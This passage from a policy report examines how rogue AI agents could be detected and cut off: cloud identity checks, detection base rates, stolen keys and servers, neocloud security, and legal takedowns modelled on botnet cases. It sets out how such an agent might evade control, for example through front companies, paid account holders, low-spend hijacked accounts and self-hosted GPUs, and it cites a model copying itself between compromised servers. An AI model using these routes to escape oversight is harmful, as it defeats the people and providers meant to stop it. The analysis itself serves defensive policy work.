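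This gives data centres outside the US a commercial reason to identify their customers, because those that don't may lose their supply of chips. But the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The agents in the earlier budget needed far fewer, either one GPU or 16. A rogue agent also has no headquarters, and the rule depends on where the customer or its parent company has one.

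The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. The Bureau of Industry and Security previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

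The European Union's main cloud proposal of 2026, the Cloud and AI Development Act, contains no close equivalent. The act would set four levels of assurance about who controls a cloud service and where it keeps data, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). These requirements concern the provider's ownership and independence rather than the identity of its customers. The proposal is still before the European Parliament, and its supporters hope it will be adopted in late 2027.

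The argument for cutting off rogue agents depends on cloud providers' power to shut off customers, and European concern about that power is one of the motives behind the Cloud and AI Development Act. In Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), Reinier van Lanschot, one of the members leading the Parliament's work on the act, complains that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off".

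### Ten agents among a million accounts

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and rogue agents control ten of them. If its detector flags 99 percent of the rogue accounts and 0.1 percent of the others, it will flag about ten rogue accounts and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so a flagged account has only about a 1 percent chance of belonging to a rogue agent.

These assumptions about the detector are optimistic. Nobody has a large collection of real rogue accounts to test a detector on, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is very low. At 5 percent, the provider would flag about 50,000 ordinary customers to find the same ten agents.

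If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off about 100 ordinary customers for each agent. Its staff could review the flags instead. At half an hour each, 1,000 reviews would take one person about three months of full-time work, which a large provider could easily afford. But the reviewer would have mostly the same billing and traffic records that the detector used. Asking the customer for an explanation might help, though a capable language model could probably write a plausible one.

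Searching a smaller group would help. Suppose all ten agents are among 10,000 recently opened accounts that are renting GPUs. The same detector would then flag about ten rogue accounts and ten ordinary ones, so half the flags would be correct. But the provider would miss any agent that had hijacked an older account.

Evidence from outside the provider can improve the odds much more. Before the detector flags an account, the odds that it is rogue are about 1 to 100,000. Afterwards they are about 1 to 100. If a certain kind of victim report is 200 times more likely for a rogue account than for an ordinary one, it multiplies the odds by 200, to about 2 to 1. A tip-off from an AI developer that is 50 times more likely would then raise them to about 100 to 1, or 99 percent. These multipliers are illustrative, and multiplying them is valid only if the evidence is independent. If the detector and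 a victim both noticed the same network scan, it should count once.

*Victim reports.* A victim can often give the provider an IP address and a time, which is enough to identify the account. The report may not show whether an AI agent, a human criminal or someone who has hacked the customer is responsible, but the provider can often suspend the account without proving which. Agents that attack people are therefore much easier for the provider to identify and shut off than agents that support themselves through ordinary work, which have no victims to report them.

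*Tip-offs from developers.* If an agent calls a developer's model over the internet, the developer can see the IP address the requests come from and warn the company hosting the agent. But the developer first has to recognize the agent, which OpenAI was slow to do in the Hugging Face attack. This method also doesn't work for an agent running open weights, because it sends the developer no requests.

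In principle, a provider could compare a fingerprint of the files on a customer's disk with that of a known model. A match with a stolen, unpublished model would be close to proof, since ordinary customers shouldn't have it. But a match with a popular open-weight model would be much weaker evidence. If one in ten ordinary GPU customers had the same files, a match would raise the odds that the customer is a rogue agent by at most a factor of ten. An exact fingerprint also stops matching once someone has trained the model further. The provider would also need the legal right and the technical means to look at the disk.

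A provider is unlikely to find a quiet agent by scanning all its customers, but could recognize one quite reliably after a complaint or a warning. Identifying the agent therefore depends heavily on victims and developers reporting it, and on how quickly the provider reads their reports.

### Renting through someone else

Identity checks establish who opened an account. The person or company that opened it may not be the one using it.

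Resellers, the most ordinary example, rent capacity from a large provider and sell it to their own customers, so the large provider may see only the reseller's account. If the provider finds a rogue agent running under that account, it can ask the reseller to act and wait for an answer, or suspend the reseller, which also cuts off the reseller's other customers. The 2024 proposal would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer identity checks. DWT notes that the government would have had no direct way to enforce those checks on the resellers.

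Intermediaries can supply large amounts of computing power. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was reportedly worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese client. The operator presumably knew the client's identity, so a stricter identity check at the data centre would not have revealed anything new. The US government needed a rule requiring the chips' supplier to ask the operator who its client was.

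Egan and Heim expected customers to hide their owners behind shell companies, and hoped that a new US requirement for companies to disclose their owners would help. The Treasury exempted American companies from that requirement in March 2025. The 2024 cloud proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. This definition might not have worked well against an AI agent, which is not legally an individual. A company that took all its instructions from an agent could truthfully name its human shareholders and pass the check.

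An agent could also spread its orders across several providers so that none sees the whole operation. Banks call a similar tactic structuring, in which customers split up large deposits to avoid reporting rules. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to detect it, but warned that US competition law might restrict what rivals can tell each other. They thought a carefully designed scheme could probably avoid this problem, as schemes for sharing information about cyberattacks have done.

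People who open accounts for an agent, whether for pay or because it has deceived them, are harder to screen out. A live face scan can expose a forged passport, but it won't expose a real person who has agreed to be scanned. That person may believe they are helping a small foreign company set up its servers. The check still puts the agent at more risk, because it has to find and perhaps pay someone for each new account, and any of them can become suspicious, report it or answer questions from the police.

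Small providers are a weakness because a rogue agent refused by the three largest cloud companies could still turn to the rest of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US*. Gaia-X, a European association that promotes shared cloud standards, puts the three largest US providers' share at close to 65 percent both in Europe and worldwide, which leaves about a third of the world market to other providers. These figures describe cloud services in general, and the three companies' share of GPU rental may be quite different because neoclouds specialize in it.

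That third includes far more GPUs than a small agent needs. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. A modern eight-GPU server uses about 10 kilowatts, so even a data centre well below that size could house hundreds of these servers. The forum participant mentioned earlier found that some suppliers already rent them out without an identity check. A small company with idle GPUs and few staff has an obvious reason to accept a stranger who pays in advance.

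Small providers have suppliers, however, and governments may find it easier to put pressure on those. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed by ABP Live. Nvidia could likewise require buyers to run basic identity checks on their customers. This would mainly affect providers that want to buy more chips, since a provider content with its current GPUs could ignore the requirement for years.

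## Machines that are stolen or owned outright

Turning away new customers does not stop an agent that has taken over someone else's account or runs on a computer in an office or a spare room. In these cases, the victim of the theft or the police may have to act.

### Stolen access to a model

Criminals already steal AI computing on a large scale, mostly by getting into models that other people pay for. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The thief obtains an API key, which is a long password that a program sends with each request, and the key's owner pays for the thief's use. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, a Google adviser says his team saw only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 and now sees an organised trade.

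Google and its security business Mandiant described that trade in a report of 2 November 2026. In some incidents the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a thief who made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars.

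The stolen keys in that case supplied a resale service that charged subscribers about $60 a month for unlimited use. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The service announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the theft and revoked their keys. Revocation evidently hurt the service, but the service must have recovered between outages, presumably by using other victims' keys.

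A rogue agent that depends on a developer's model could keep running on stolen keys in the same way. The developer or the cloud company running the model could still cut it off once they recognized its requests.

### Stolen processors

To run its own weights, an agent needs processors it controls, which a stolen key doesn't provide. Intruders have started taking those too. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes an intruder who entered a company's Google Cloud environment using an access token a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder applied for a larger quota of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and ran several large machines at the company's expense. SiliconANGLE dates the theft to April 2026. Recent cards in that line have 48 or 96 gigabytes of memory. With some compression, either size could hold the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that copied itself between compromised servers in Palisade's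 tests.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects an espionage group of running an open-weight model inside cloud environments it had broken into. Google calls the group UNC6508 and links it to China. No AI developer could see the group's requests, so detection depended mostly on the victims. Some of the group's earlier intrusions had gone unnoticed for more than a year.

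As far as anyone knows, people directed both of these operations, but a rogue agent could use the same kind of access and would probably be harder to notice than the LLMjackers. A company will notice $100,000 of stolen computing in a day. At the rents assumed earlier, one copy of an agent on a single GPU uses $24 to $48 worth a day, which a company with a large cloud bill might overlook for months. Ticong points out that research organisations are especially likely to miss unauthorized AI work because they already use so much computing.

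### Servers left open

Some owners leave their machines open to anyone. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but it doesn't ask for a password. An owner who connects it directly to the internet lets strangers use the models on it and add others (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*).

Estimates of how many such servers exist vary widely. SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 distinct hosts in 130 countries, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026). Nearly half of them advertised models that can call other software. That total includes every host seen over months of scanning, and many had presumably gone offline or changed address by the end. Censys' *Ollama Drama* gives a count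 of about 10,600, which excludes machines that looked like honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders).

The most recent count is lower still. On 10 November 2026 the security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, of which 4,209 (55 percent) showed signs of outside access. Cornelißen reports that 1,817 servers listed models loaded from a bare numerical address. Outsiders have therefore been adding files to these machines, though many of the traces may come from people testing what they could reach.

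Owners also expose programs other than Ollama. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) cites a count of 36,769 exposed AI services, of which 2 percent required a login. The count comes from a company that sells VPNs and stands to gain from alarm. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports a finding by Censys, which sells scanning, that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63 percent in nine months.

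An open server may be an old laptop or an eight-GPU machine, so these counts are a poor guide to how much computing power is available. If one in ten of the 7,675 servers Rapid7 counted had a GPU good enough to run a useful agent, about 770 copies could run on them. The copies would have to share those machines with the owners and earlier intruders.

### The neocloud warning

A break-in at a neocloud, a company that rents out GPUs, could supply far more. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity". He expected the next agents that successfully go rogue to try to take one over and run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help.

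The reply that Asianet Newsable quotes came from Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, who offered his firm's help. For the neoclouds, the article lists only measures they had already taken. CoreWeave described its access controls, encryption and network controls, and Nebius had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike.

Tests published a few weeks earlier support what Sutskever says about the state of security. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters at 25 neoclouds between April and July. The testers relied on weaknesses that were already public, some more than three years old. They found outdated software and poor separation between customers. At one provider they could run code on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using a second account of their own. Within the 90 days the testers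 allowed, the providers either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let the testers verify the fixes.

The testers worked on machines that the neoclouds had given them, so their results show how far a customer, or someone who had hijacked a customer's account, might spread, but not that an outsider could take over a whole provider. A takeover would be much worse, because the provider could no longer trust its records of who is running what, or the control system it uses to shut machines off. The provider could still cut the power, but that would disconnect its other customers too.

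Intruders do get into companies in this part of the industry. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at Lightning AI and at Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses. The Fireworks breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

### What victims and providers can do

Providers can revoke a stolen key very quickly if they automate the process, but the automation has to cover every service the key opens. In 2024 Permiso Security deliberately leaked one of its own Amazon keys. Within minutes someone was using it to run a sex-chat service, and made more than 75,000 model calls in two days, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Amazon's systems detected the leak and stopped the key from starting new machines, but the restriction didn't cover Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling AI models. Amazon has since added it. Permiso ignored the warnings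 on purpose, so an ordinary customer might have ended the theft sooner.

Intruders also prepare for losing a key. In Google's cases, some created extra accounts for themselves, including one disguised as a billing tool. The victim therefore has to cancel the original key and also find and remove everything the intruder set up.

A hard spending limit works even if nobody is watching. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a company's own accounting agent, which got stuck in a loop and spent about $50,000 in less than an hour. At that rate, a limit of $1,000 a day would have stopped it in a little over a minute. The same limit would stop a $100,000-a-day theft after about 15 minutes, but it would never stop an agent that spends $48 a day. Companies also hesitate to set hard limits that could shut down their own service on a busy day, and an intruder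 with enough access may raise the limits.

Anyone scanning the internet can find an open server, but they usually get only its IP address, so they have to ask the internet provider or hosting company to pass on a warning. The owner then has to read it and act. Patching closes the hole that the intruder used but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

### Removing malware by warrant

If the owners do nothing, the US government can sometimes clean their machines without asking them first. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, a federal judge can normally authorize searches only in the judge's own district, so one warrant can't cover a botnet spread across the country. Since December 2016, a single judge has been able to authorize remote access to computers in five or more districts if hackers have damaged them. Another provision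 covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means.

Investigators normally have 14 days to carry out a warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but can do so afterwards. The rule's text covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but the Justice Department has also used the rule to delete malware, with judges' approval.

The figures below come mainly from the Justice Department's announcements.

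| | Qakbot | KV botnet | PlugX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it was | Malware that let ransomware gangs into computers | Hijacked routers that hid Chinese state hackers | Chinese state-backed spying malware |
| Machines | Over 700,000 identified, over 200,000 of them in the US | Hundreds of US routers | About 4,258 US computers and networks cleaned |
| Method | The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic and sent an uninstaller | The FBI deleted the malware and blocked its return | The FBI triggered the malware's own delete command |
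| Time | A few days in August 2023 | Weeks, from December 2023 | August 2024 to January 2025, under nine warrants |
| Reinfection | New Qakbot emails by December 2023 | Possible after a restart | Possible from infected USB drives |

Qakbot shows how quickly a removal can reach a very large number of machines. But the 700,000 figure counts computers that the FBI identified as infected, and not all of them necessarily received the uninstaller. The uninstaller also did not remove any other malware that Qakbot had let in. The FBI had arrested nobody, and within four months Microsoft saw a small new Qakbot campaign. When US prosecutors charged the alleged leader in May 2025, they said he and his associates had continued using other methods.

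The FBI's fix for routers in the KV botnet lasted only until the owner restarted the device. Many of the routers were too old to receive security updates from their makers, so restarting one left it open to attack again. Researchers at the network company Lumen saw the hackers target about 2,100 routers over three days in December 2023. Lumen blocked the servers involved and that attempt failed, but in November 2024 the firm SecurityScorecard reported that the group was using old routers again.

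PlugX took much longer. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia gained control of a server address that the malware contacted for instructions, and the first US warrant followed 11 months later. Over that period and the months of removal, at least 45,000 US internet addresses contacted that server. One computer can use several addresses, so the FBI may have missed fewer than 40,000 machines. It still had to keep returning to court as infected computers came online. This version of PlugX also copies itself onto USB drives, and cleaning a computer doesn't remove it from drives that aren't plugged in.

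Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents more capable than OpenAI's could take over the internet with a "persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Rule 41 would probably cover many of the hijacked machines in the US, but the FBI would still need a way to reach them. In all three operations, it reached infected machines through the malware's own communications, and PlugX had a built-in delete command. Agents that coordinate through ordinary websites, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, may have no equivalent channel or command. The FBI would then have to get into each machine separately or persuade its owner to wipe it.

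### Hardware with a real owner

An agent could avoid most of these remedies by running on hardware that someone had bought for it. One gaming card is enough to start with. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025 at a list price of about $2,000, has 32 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for the agent's working text.

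The card would also be fast enough. The GPU must read essentially all 13.5 gigabytes of weights to produce each token, and this card can read about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 130 tokens a second (1,800 ÷ 13.5) for a single agent. Actual speeds are lower, but probably still above the 50 tokens a second per agent in the earlier forum calculation. Compression reduces accuracy somewhat, so the agent might do worse than the same model did in Palisade's tests.

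Nobody is likely to notice one such machine. It might draw 700 watts, or about 500 kilowatt-hours a month. That is more than half of what an average US household uses, but not far above what charging an electric car might add. A shop keeps a record of the sale but has no reason to report it. If the model runs locally, the network traffic is tiny, because 50 tokens a second is only a few hundred bytes, thousands of times less than a video stream. The agent would generate more traffic if it browsed the web or attacked other computers.

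Running a 1-terabyte model takes roughly 40 gaming cards or two eight-GPU servers, and about 20 kilowatts of power, as much as 17 average US homes use. That much power use would stand out in a house but not in a workshop or small office building. The server's seller would probably record a company name and delivery address, but a front company can supply both.

Even when a site attracts attention, heavy electricity use doesn't show what the electricity is for. In 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because of its heat and wiring. They found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity. Mining itself is legal, so the police would have had little to charge the miners with if they had paid for their power.

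A group of machines in one place probably becomes difficult to hide once it draws a few hundred kilowatts. A thousand single-card machines in one building would draw about 700 kilowatts, nearly as much as 600 homes. A site like that usually needs an agreement with the electricity company, industrial cooling and people to replace broken parts. The electricity company wouldn't notice the same machines if they were spread over a thousand homes, but the agent would need a thousand people willing to house them.

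An agent needs a person's help to run even one machine of its own. It can order a graphics card, but a person has to take delivery, plug it in and put their name on the lease and the electricity account. That person could expose the agent, as could someone who opened a cloud account for it. The police can also seize the machine under an ordinary search warrant if they can show a judge probable cause.

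## Seizing domain names and servers: the record against malware

Cleaning hijacked machines one at a time is slow, so police and companies have usually attacked botnets through the command servers that send the machines instructions. Most malware does little for the criminals behind it until it receives those instructions. If defenders take over the server's address, the computers stay infected but the criminals can no longer direct them.

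### How an infected computer finds its orders

The simplest malware contacts its server at a fixed numerical IP address, so a hosting company can cut the criminals off from every infected machine by disconnecting that one server. Criminals therefore tend to use domain names. The infected computer looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS), which returns whatever IP address the name's owner has entered. If a hosting company removes the server, the criminals rent another and change the entry, and the infected computers find the new server the next time they look up the name.

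A registrar or registry can cut infected machines off from their controller by suspending the domain name, so that lookups fail, or by redirecting it to a server run by defenders, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole records the IP address of every machine that connects, which gives defenders a rough count of the botnet and lets them ask internet providers to warn affected customers. Defenders often can't use the sinkhole to command the machines, because careful malware authors make their programs check each instruction for a cryptographic signature.

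Police can also seize the server if it is somewhere their warrants apply or if the hosting company cooperates. Unlike a domain name, a server may hold stolen passwords and records of the criminals' customers. But unless the police seize the domain names too, the criminals can point those names to a new server within hours.

### Suing an unknown defendant

In the United States, a company can get domain names redirected and servers disconnected without waiting for a prosecutor. Microsoft did this in 2010 against Waledac, a botnet it believed could send over 1.5 billion spam emails a day. The tactic was new against malware, according to ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*. Such a case usually goes as follows.

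1. The company traces the botnet's domain names and servers and files a complaint against "John Does", meaning defendants it can't yet name. It asks the judge to seal the case so that the defendants can't read about it.
2. It asks for a temporary restraining order without notice. Defendants normally have a right to respond first. ICANN's *DNS Abuse*, a presentation from the archive of the body that coordinates the domain name system, explains the exception: botnet operators who received notice could move the botnet and destroy evidence.
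3. If the judge agrees, the company serves the order on the registries, registrars and hosting companies, which redirect the names or disconnect the servers.
4. The court unseals the case, and the company tries to notify the defendants, often by publishing the papers online and emailing the addresses they gave when they registered the names.
5. The restraining order lasts 14 days unless the judge extends it. Before it runs out, the judge holds a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which can keep the names out of the defendants' hands while the case continues.
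6. If no defendant appears, the company asks for a default judgment and a permanent injunction.

The judge in the Waledac case granted the restraining order, covering 277 domain names, on 22 February 2010, according to Microsoft's Tim Cranton. *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* (Prince, 2010) reports that no defendant came forward and that a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment on 3 September. On 27 October the court ordered the domains transferred to Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010). The permanent transfer took eight months, but the restraining order had let Microsoft cut off the botnet at the start. According to ICANN's presentation, 70,000 to 90,000 computers were freed from the criminals' control.

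A company can do this because the harm gives it its own legal claims. The *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in a later Microsoft case, lists three. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims of hacking sue for their losses. The Lanham Act protects trademarks, which criminals infringe when they pass off their messages or software as Microsoft's. Trespass to chattels is an old common-law claim for interfering with someone else's movable property, such as a mail server. To get the order, Microsoft has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, but it doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt or catch anyone.

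Microsoft has since added other legal grounds. In June 2026 it sued over two malware programs, StealC and Amadey, under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written for organised crime. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) reports that separate criminals developed the programs but both relied on the same infrastructure. The shared infrastructure let Microsoft treat the two operations as one conspiracy and bring a single case.

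The companies that carry out the order are usually not defendants. An injunction binds only the defendants and people who knowingly help them, so it does not bind a registry that sold a name in good faith. Microsoft has relied on the All Writs Act to reach such companies. This 1789 law lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their decisions effective. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld its use to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

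Computerworld's *Court order helps Microsoft tear down Waledac botnet* reports that all 277 of the botnet's domain names ended in .com, so one American company, Verisign, could disable them all. In 2025 Microsoft moved against Lumma, a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals. Faegre Drinker's *The Lumma Seizure* describes an order requiring third parties that owned or ran the suspect domains to hand control to Microsoft. Companies abroad may comply with such an order voluntarily, but a US judge has little power to compel those that refuse.

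### If no person runs the agent

A plaintiff can easily sue John Does when it merely doesn't know who they are, and sometimes it later finds out. In a 2013 botnet case against 18 John Does, Microsoft later sought a default judgment against a named man, Dmitry Chupakhin, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2014). With a rogue agent, there may be nobody to find, and the AI system itself can't be sued because it has no legal personality.

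A plaintiff could probably still start the case, since it wouldn't yet know whether a person was behind the agent. The most likely defendants would be whoever launched the agent and whoever registered its domain names. Someone who launched an agent and forgot about it might argue that they never intended to break into anything, and both the hacking law and trespass to chattels require some form of intent. But that person would have little reason to fight for the domain.

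The case is harder when the evidence shows that no person is responsible. US trademark law lets a trademark owner sue a domain name itself if the registrant can't be found, but only if the name infringes the trademark. The government can similarly bring a forfeiture case against property used in certain crimes, but it would have to explain how there was a crime if no person committed it. No US court appears to have ruled on such a case. If the harm were continuing, a judge might well grant the order even with no defendant, as judges do now when no John Doe appears in court.

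Registrars can also act without a court. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required a registrar with actionable evidence of DNS abuse to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. Before then, a registrar only had to investigate reports and respond appropriately. A registry must now either act itself or refer the evidence to the registrar. ICANN can end the accreditation of a registrar that persistently breaks its contract, which would stop it from selling names under endings such as .com. These contracts don't cover country endings such as .de or .ru, whose registries set their own rules.

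The contracts define DNS abuse as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false site) and spam used to deliver any of these. A domain used to coordinate agents on hijacked computers would probably qualify as part of a botnet, but one used to coordinate agents on rented machines might not. A website where an agent sold ordinary programming work almost certainly wouldn't count as DNS abuse. The registrar's own terms might still let it suspend those domains, but it would have no duty to.

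### Conficker: blocking 50,000 names a day

The 2009 campaign against Conficker shows how much work blocking can take when the malware's author fights back. Most details below come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared on 21 November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. One security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

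The worm had no fixed command server. Each day, every infected computer ran the same formula to produce 250 random-looking domain names, and tried to contact them every three hours. The author could run the same formula and had to register only one of the names to reach the infected computers. Researchers soon worked out the formula and could list the names in advance, but they had to block every one to cut the author off.

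Defenders had recently lost a similar contest. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company that housed the servers controlling Srizbi, a spam botnet. Spam fell by 60 to 75 percent for a time, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*. The infected computers then began looking for new control servers at domain names generated by their software. The security firm FireEye registered those names before the criminals could, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to, and the criminals regained control.

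The Conficker defenders therefore needed to register domain names for free. In late January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, the registry for .biz, for help, and ICANN agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. Three companies managed all five domain endings used by the worm's first version. The second version had added three country endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the .cn names more readily than the group had expected. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

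The author responded within days. A version that could update without contacting a domain appeared on 16 February, and a major rewrite, Conficker C, followed later that month. From 1 April, version C was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day under 116 endings, most of them run by individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking of these names in more than 100 countries.

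Meanwhile, the group had to stop older versions from upgrading to version C. Some machines had already upgraded on 5 March, and more did after the group missed two domain names through human error on 10 and 17 March. Nearly a million computers upgraded in all.

Most of the country registries agreed to help. A few said their national rules forbade it, some wanted a court order before blocking a name that someone already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The formula sometimes produced a name that was in legitimate use. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to a sinkhole so that millions of infected computers wouldn't overwhelm its website. The group mistakenly took down a few legitimate sites and restored them when their owners complained.

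On 1 April the group had blocked every name. A missed name would also have mattered less by then, because each computer with version C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. Only about 1 percent of those computers would have tried the missed name that day, whereas computers with the first version tried the whole list.

But version C could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. Some defenders suspected the author had added the 50,000 names mainly to wear defenders out. A week later, the author used the direct channel to install a fake antivirus program and Waledac, the spam malware that Microsoft went to court over the following year.

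The group considered its greatest success to be preventing the author from gaining control of the botnet. That is fair for the older versions, which were on most of the infected machines, but the April update shows that the author could still reach computers with version C. It is also unclear how hard the author was trying, since publicity may have scared the author off, according to the review.

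By its own account, the group's greatest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, 5 to 13 million machines still had the older versions. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* also lists the failure to identify the worm's author. The defenders therefore had to keep blocking domain names every day, because the author could return whenever they stopped. Many of the defenders were volunteers working nights and weekends. By the time of the review, some country registries had said they would no longer block names for version C.

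### How long disruptions have lasted

Later operations have mostly bought weeks or months.

| Target | What defenders took | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Waledac, February 2010 | 277 domain names | Microsoft kept the names; Kelihos, a botnet that researchers linked to Waledac, appeared within a year |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | 120 of 128 known servers | Operators added servers within days and ran new campaigns by January 2021 |
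| Emotet, January 2021 | Several hundred servers | Returned after nearly ten months |
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 2,300 domain names | Began rebuilding within weeks |
| DanaBot, May 2025 | Its command infrastructure | Returned after about six months |
| StealC, June 2026 | Part of a haul of 326 servers and 142 domain names, shared with Amadey | Police removed another 102 servers by November |

TrickBot was malware that gave ransomware gangs access to companies. Microsoft obtained a court order against it in October 2020, in a case that included a copyright claim because the malware used Microsoft's code. Microsoft found 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one of those. By 18 October, Microsoft had disabled 94 percent of the servers it knew about. But the operators were still free, and they kept the botnet going until they abandoned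 it in early 2022.

The operation against Emotet, another botnet that opened the way for ransomware, went further. Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021, Ukrainian police arrested two people, and German police sent infected computers an update that later removed the malware. But TrickBot had survived the operation against it, and in November its operators undid much of the work against Emotet by using their own infected machines to install Emotet again.

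The Lumma Stealer malware recovered faster. It had infected 394,000 Windows computers in two months, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft leads crackdown on Lumma Stealer malware with DOJ, Europol and others*. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports that the company filed its case on 13 May 2025 and acted against the domains while the US government seized Lumma's central command structure. When the operators set up three replacement domains, the Justice Department seized them the next day. But Lumma's developer said the main server was in a country where the authorities had no access, as SecurityWeek reports, and hundreds of new command addresses appeared within weeks. The security firm Trend Micro saw only a slight, brief dip in the number of its customer accounts targeted by Lumma.

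Lumma suffered more that autumn, when someone published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro reported that activity fell markedly and many customers moved to two rival programs, Vidar and StealC. Activity began rising again in the week of 20 October, and *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) relays another security firm's report of a surge by February 2026. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Vidar had filled gaps left by the action against Lumma.

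Since 2024, police in several countries have carried out Operation Endgame, a series of joint actions against malware that opens the way for ransomware. eSecurity Planet's *Operation Endgame Dismantles 1,025 Malware Servers* reports that the operation took down roughly 300 servers and 650 domains in May 2025, then 1,025 servers and 20 domains in November, when police also made one arrest. DanaBot, one of the programs targeted in May, was back by November with command servers on the Tor network, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

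In the latest round, in November 2026, police from nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains belonging to three malware operations, according to Otto (2026), *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. One was StealC, which they had already targeted in June. *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Blik op Nieuws) reports that police had watched continuously for new StealC servers since June and removed 102, about five a week.

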